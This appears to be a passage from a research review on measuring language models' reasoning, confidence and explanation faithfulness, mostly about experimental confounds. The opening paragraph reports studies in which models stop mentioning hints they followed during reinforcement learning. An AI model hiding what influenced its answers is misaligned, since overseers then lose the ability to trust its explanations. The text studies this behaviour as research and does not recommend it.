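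Studies of disclosure during training have had mixed results. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model became less likely to mention the hints it followed as ordinary reinforcement learning went on. Dhoot and colleagues found no significant change during reinforcement learning for OLMo-3. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that OLMo-3's explanations became more useful for predicting its behaviour over the later stages of training. These findings can all be true, because an explanation can help predict behaviour in general and still omit a particular hint.

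Successive checkpoints differ in their training data as well as the training method, so a better experiment would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same problems with different rewards. Tsvilodub and colleagues did something similar when they penalised reasoning that continued after a model had determined whether information was missing. Reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and the models became better at abstaining. The training may also have changed the models' confidence, and measuring it before and after would help to separate that effect from a change in habit.

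### Results that could mislead

Selecting questions by a noisy confidence score can create a false effect of difficulty. Suppose that real confidence averages 85% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and that half of the variation in the score within each group is noise. The researchers choose questions from both groups with a score of 95%. On average, the model's real confidence in them would be

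easy questions: 85 + 0.5 × (95 − 85) = 90%

hard questions: 50 + 0.5 × (95 − 50) = 72.5%

The two groups of questions have the same score, but the model is less confident about the hard ones. If the model writes more on the hard questions, the researchers could mistake an effect of confidence for an effect of difficulty. To avoid this, they should select questions with one measurement and check the groups with another, for example by rewording each question.

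Difficulty scores can be noisy too. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from five attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time will succeed in all five attempts about a third of the time.

Researchers should also measure confidence before the model writes any reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes changes in confidence to expressions of confidence in the reasoning, not to the reasoning's length. A confidence score taken after the reasoning could therefore partly reflect the model's choice of words.

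A steering direction can represent several properties at once, as we saw with confidence and difficulty. The best way to isolate confidence is to compare confident and unsure attempts at the same question, so that difficulty and topic cancel out. This won't work at the end of the prompt, where the activations are identical on every attempt. Researchers could instead compare paraphrases of a question that leave the model more or less confident, and use many questions so that no particular wording dominates.

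Counting long replies as reasoning could also make difficulty appear to have an effect when it has none, because hard questions are often longer and a model may restate them. Suppose the model restates 20% of hard questions and 5% of easy ones without working through them. A count of long replies would show a 15-point difference even if reasoning were equally common on both.

A judge like the one Ariel and colleagues used avoids this. On GSM8K, models varied in how much more accurate their requested answers were than their forced ones. The share of replies that the judge marked as reasoning explained 66% of this variation, while the share of long replies explained 41%. Length can also distort internal measurements. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* shows that longer replies automatically change statistics about the path of a model's activations.

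A prompt meant to change the pressure to answer may also suggest that a question is difficult. Kumaran and colleagues' abstention prompt warned that "some questions may have NO correct answer", although every question had one. A model that reasoned more after this warning might be checking whether the question had a correct answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues told models to stop reasoning as soon as possible if they had to abstain, which directly affects the reasoning length being measured.

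A prompt's wording can affect models more than the facts it gives. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models negotiating with each other reached more deals when each turn included a vague reminder to act urgently than when it stated the time remaining. Prompt length matters too. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of distracting text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions could halve it. An explanation of penalties might therefore shorten reasoning just by making the prompt longer.

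Researchers could reduce these problems by using the same text in every condition and changing only the numbers, such as setting a penalty at 1 point or 8 points. They should also include questions on which the model is already certain. If a larger penalty makes the model write out its reasoning for 2 plus 3, it is probably reacting to the prompt rather than to doubt about the answer.
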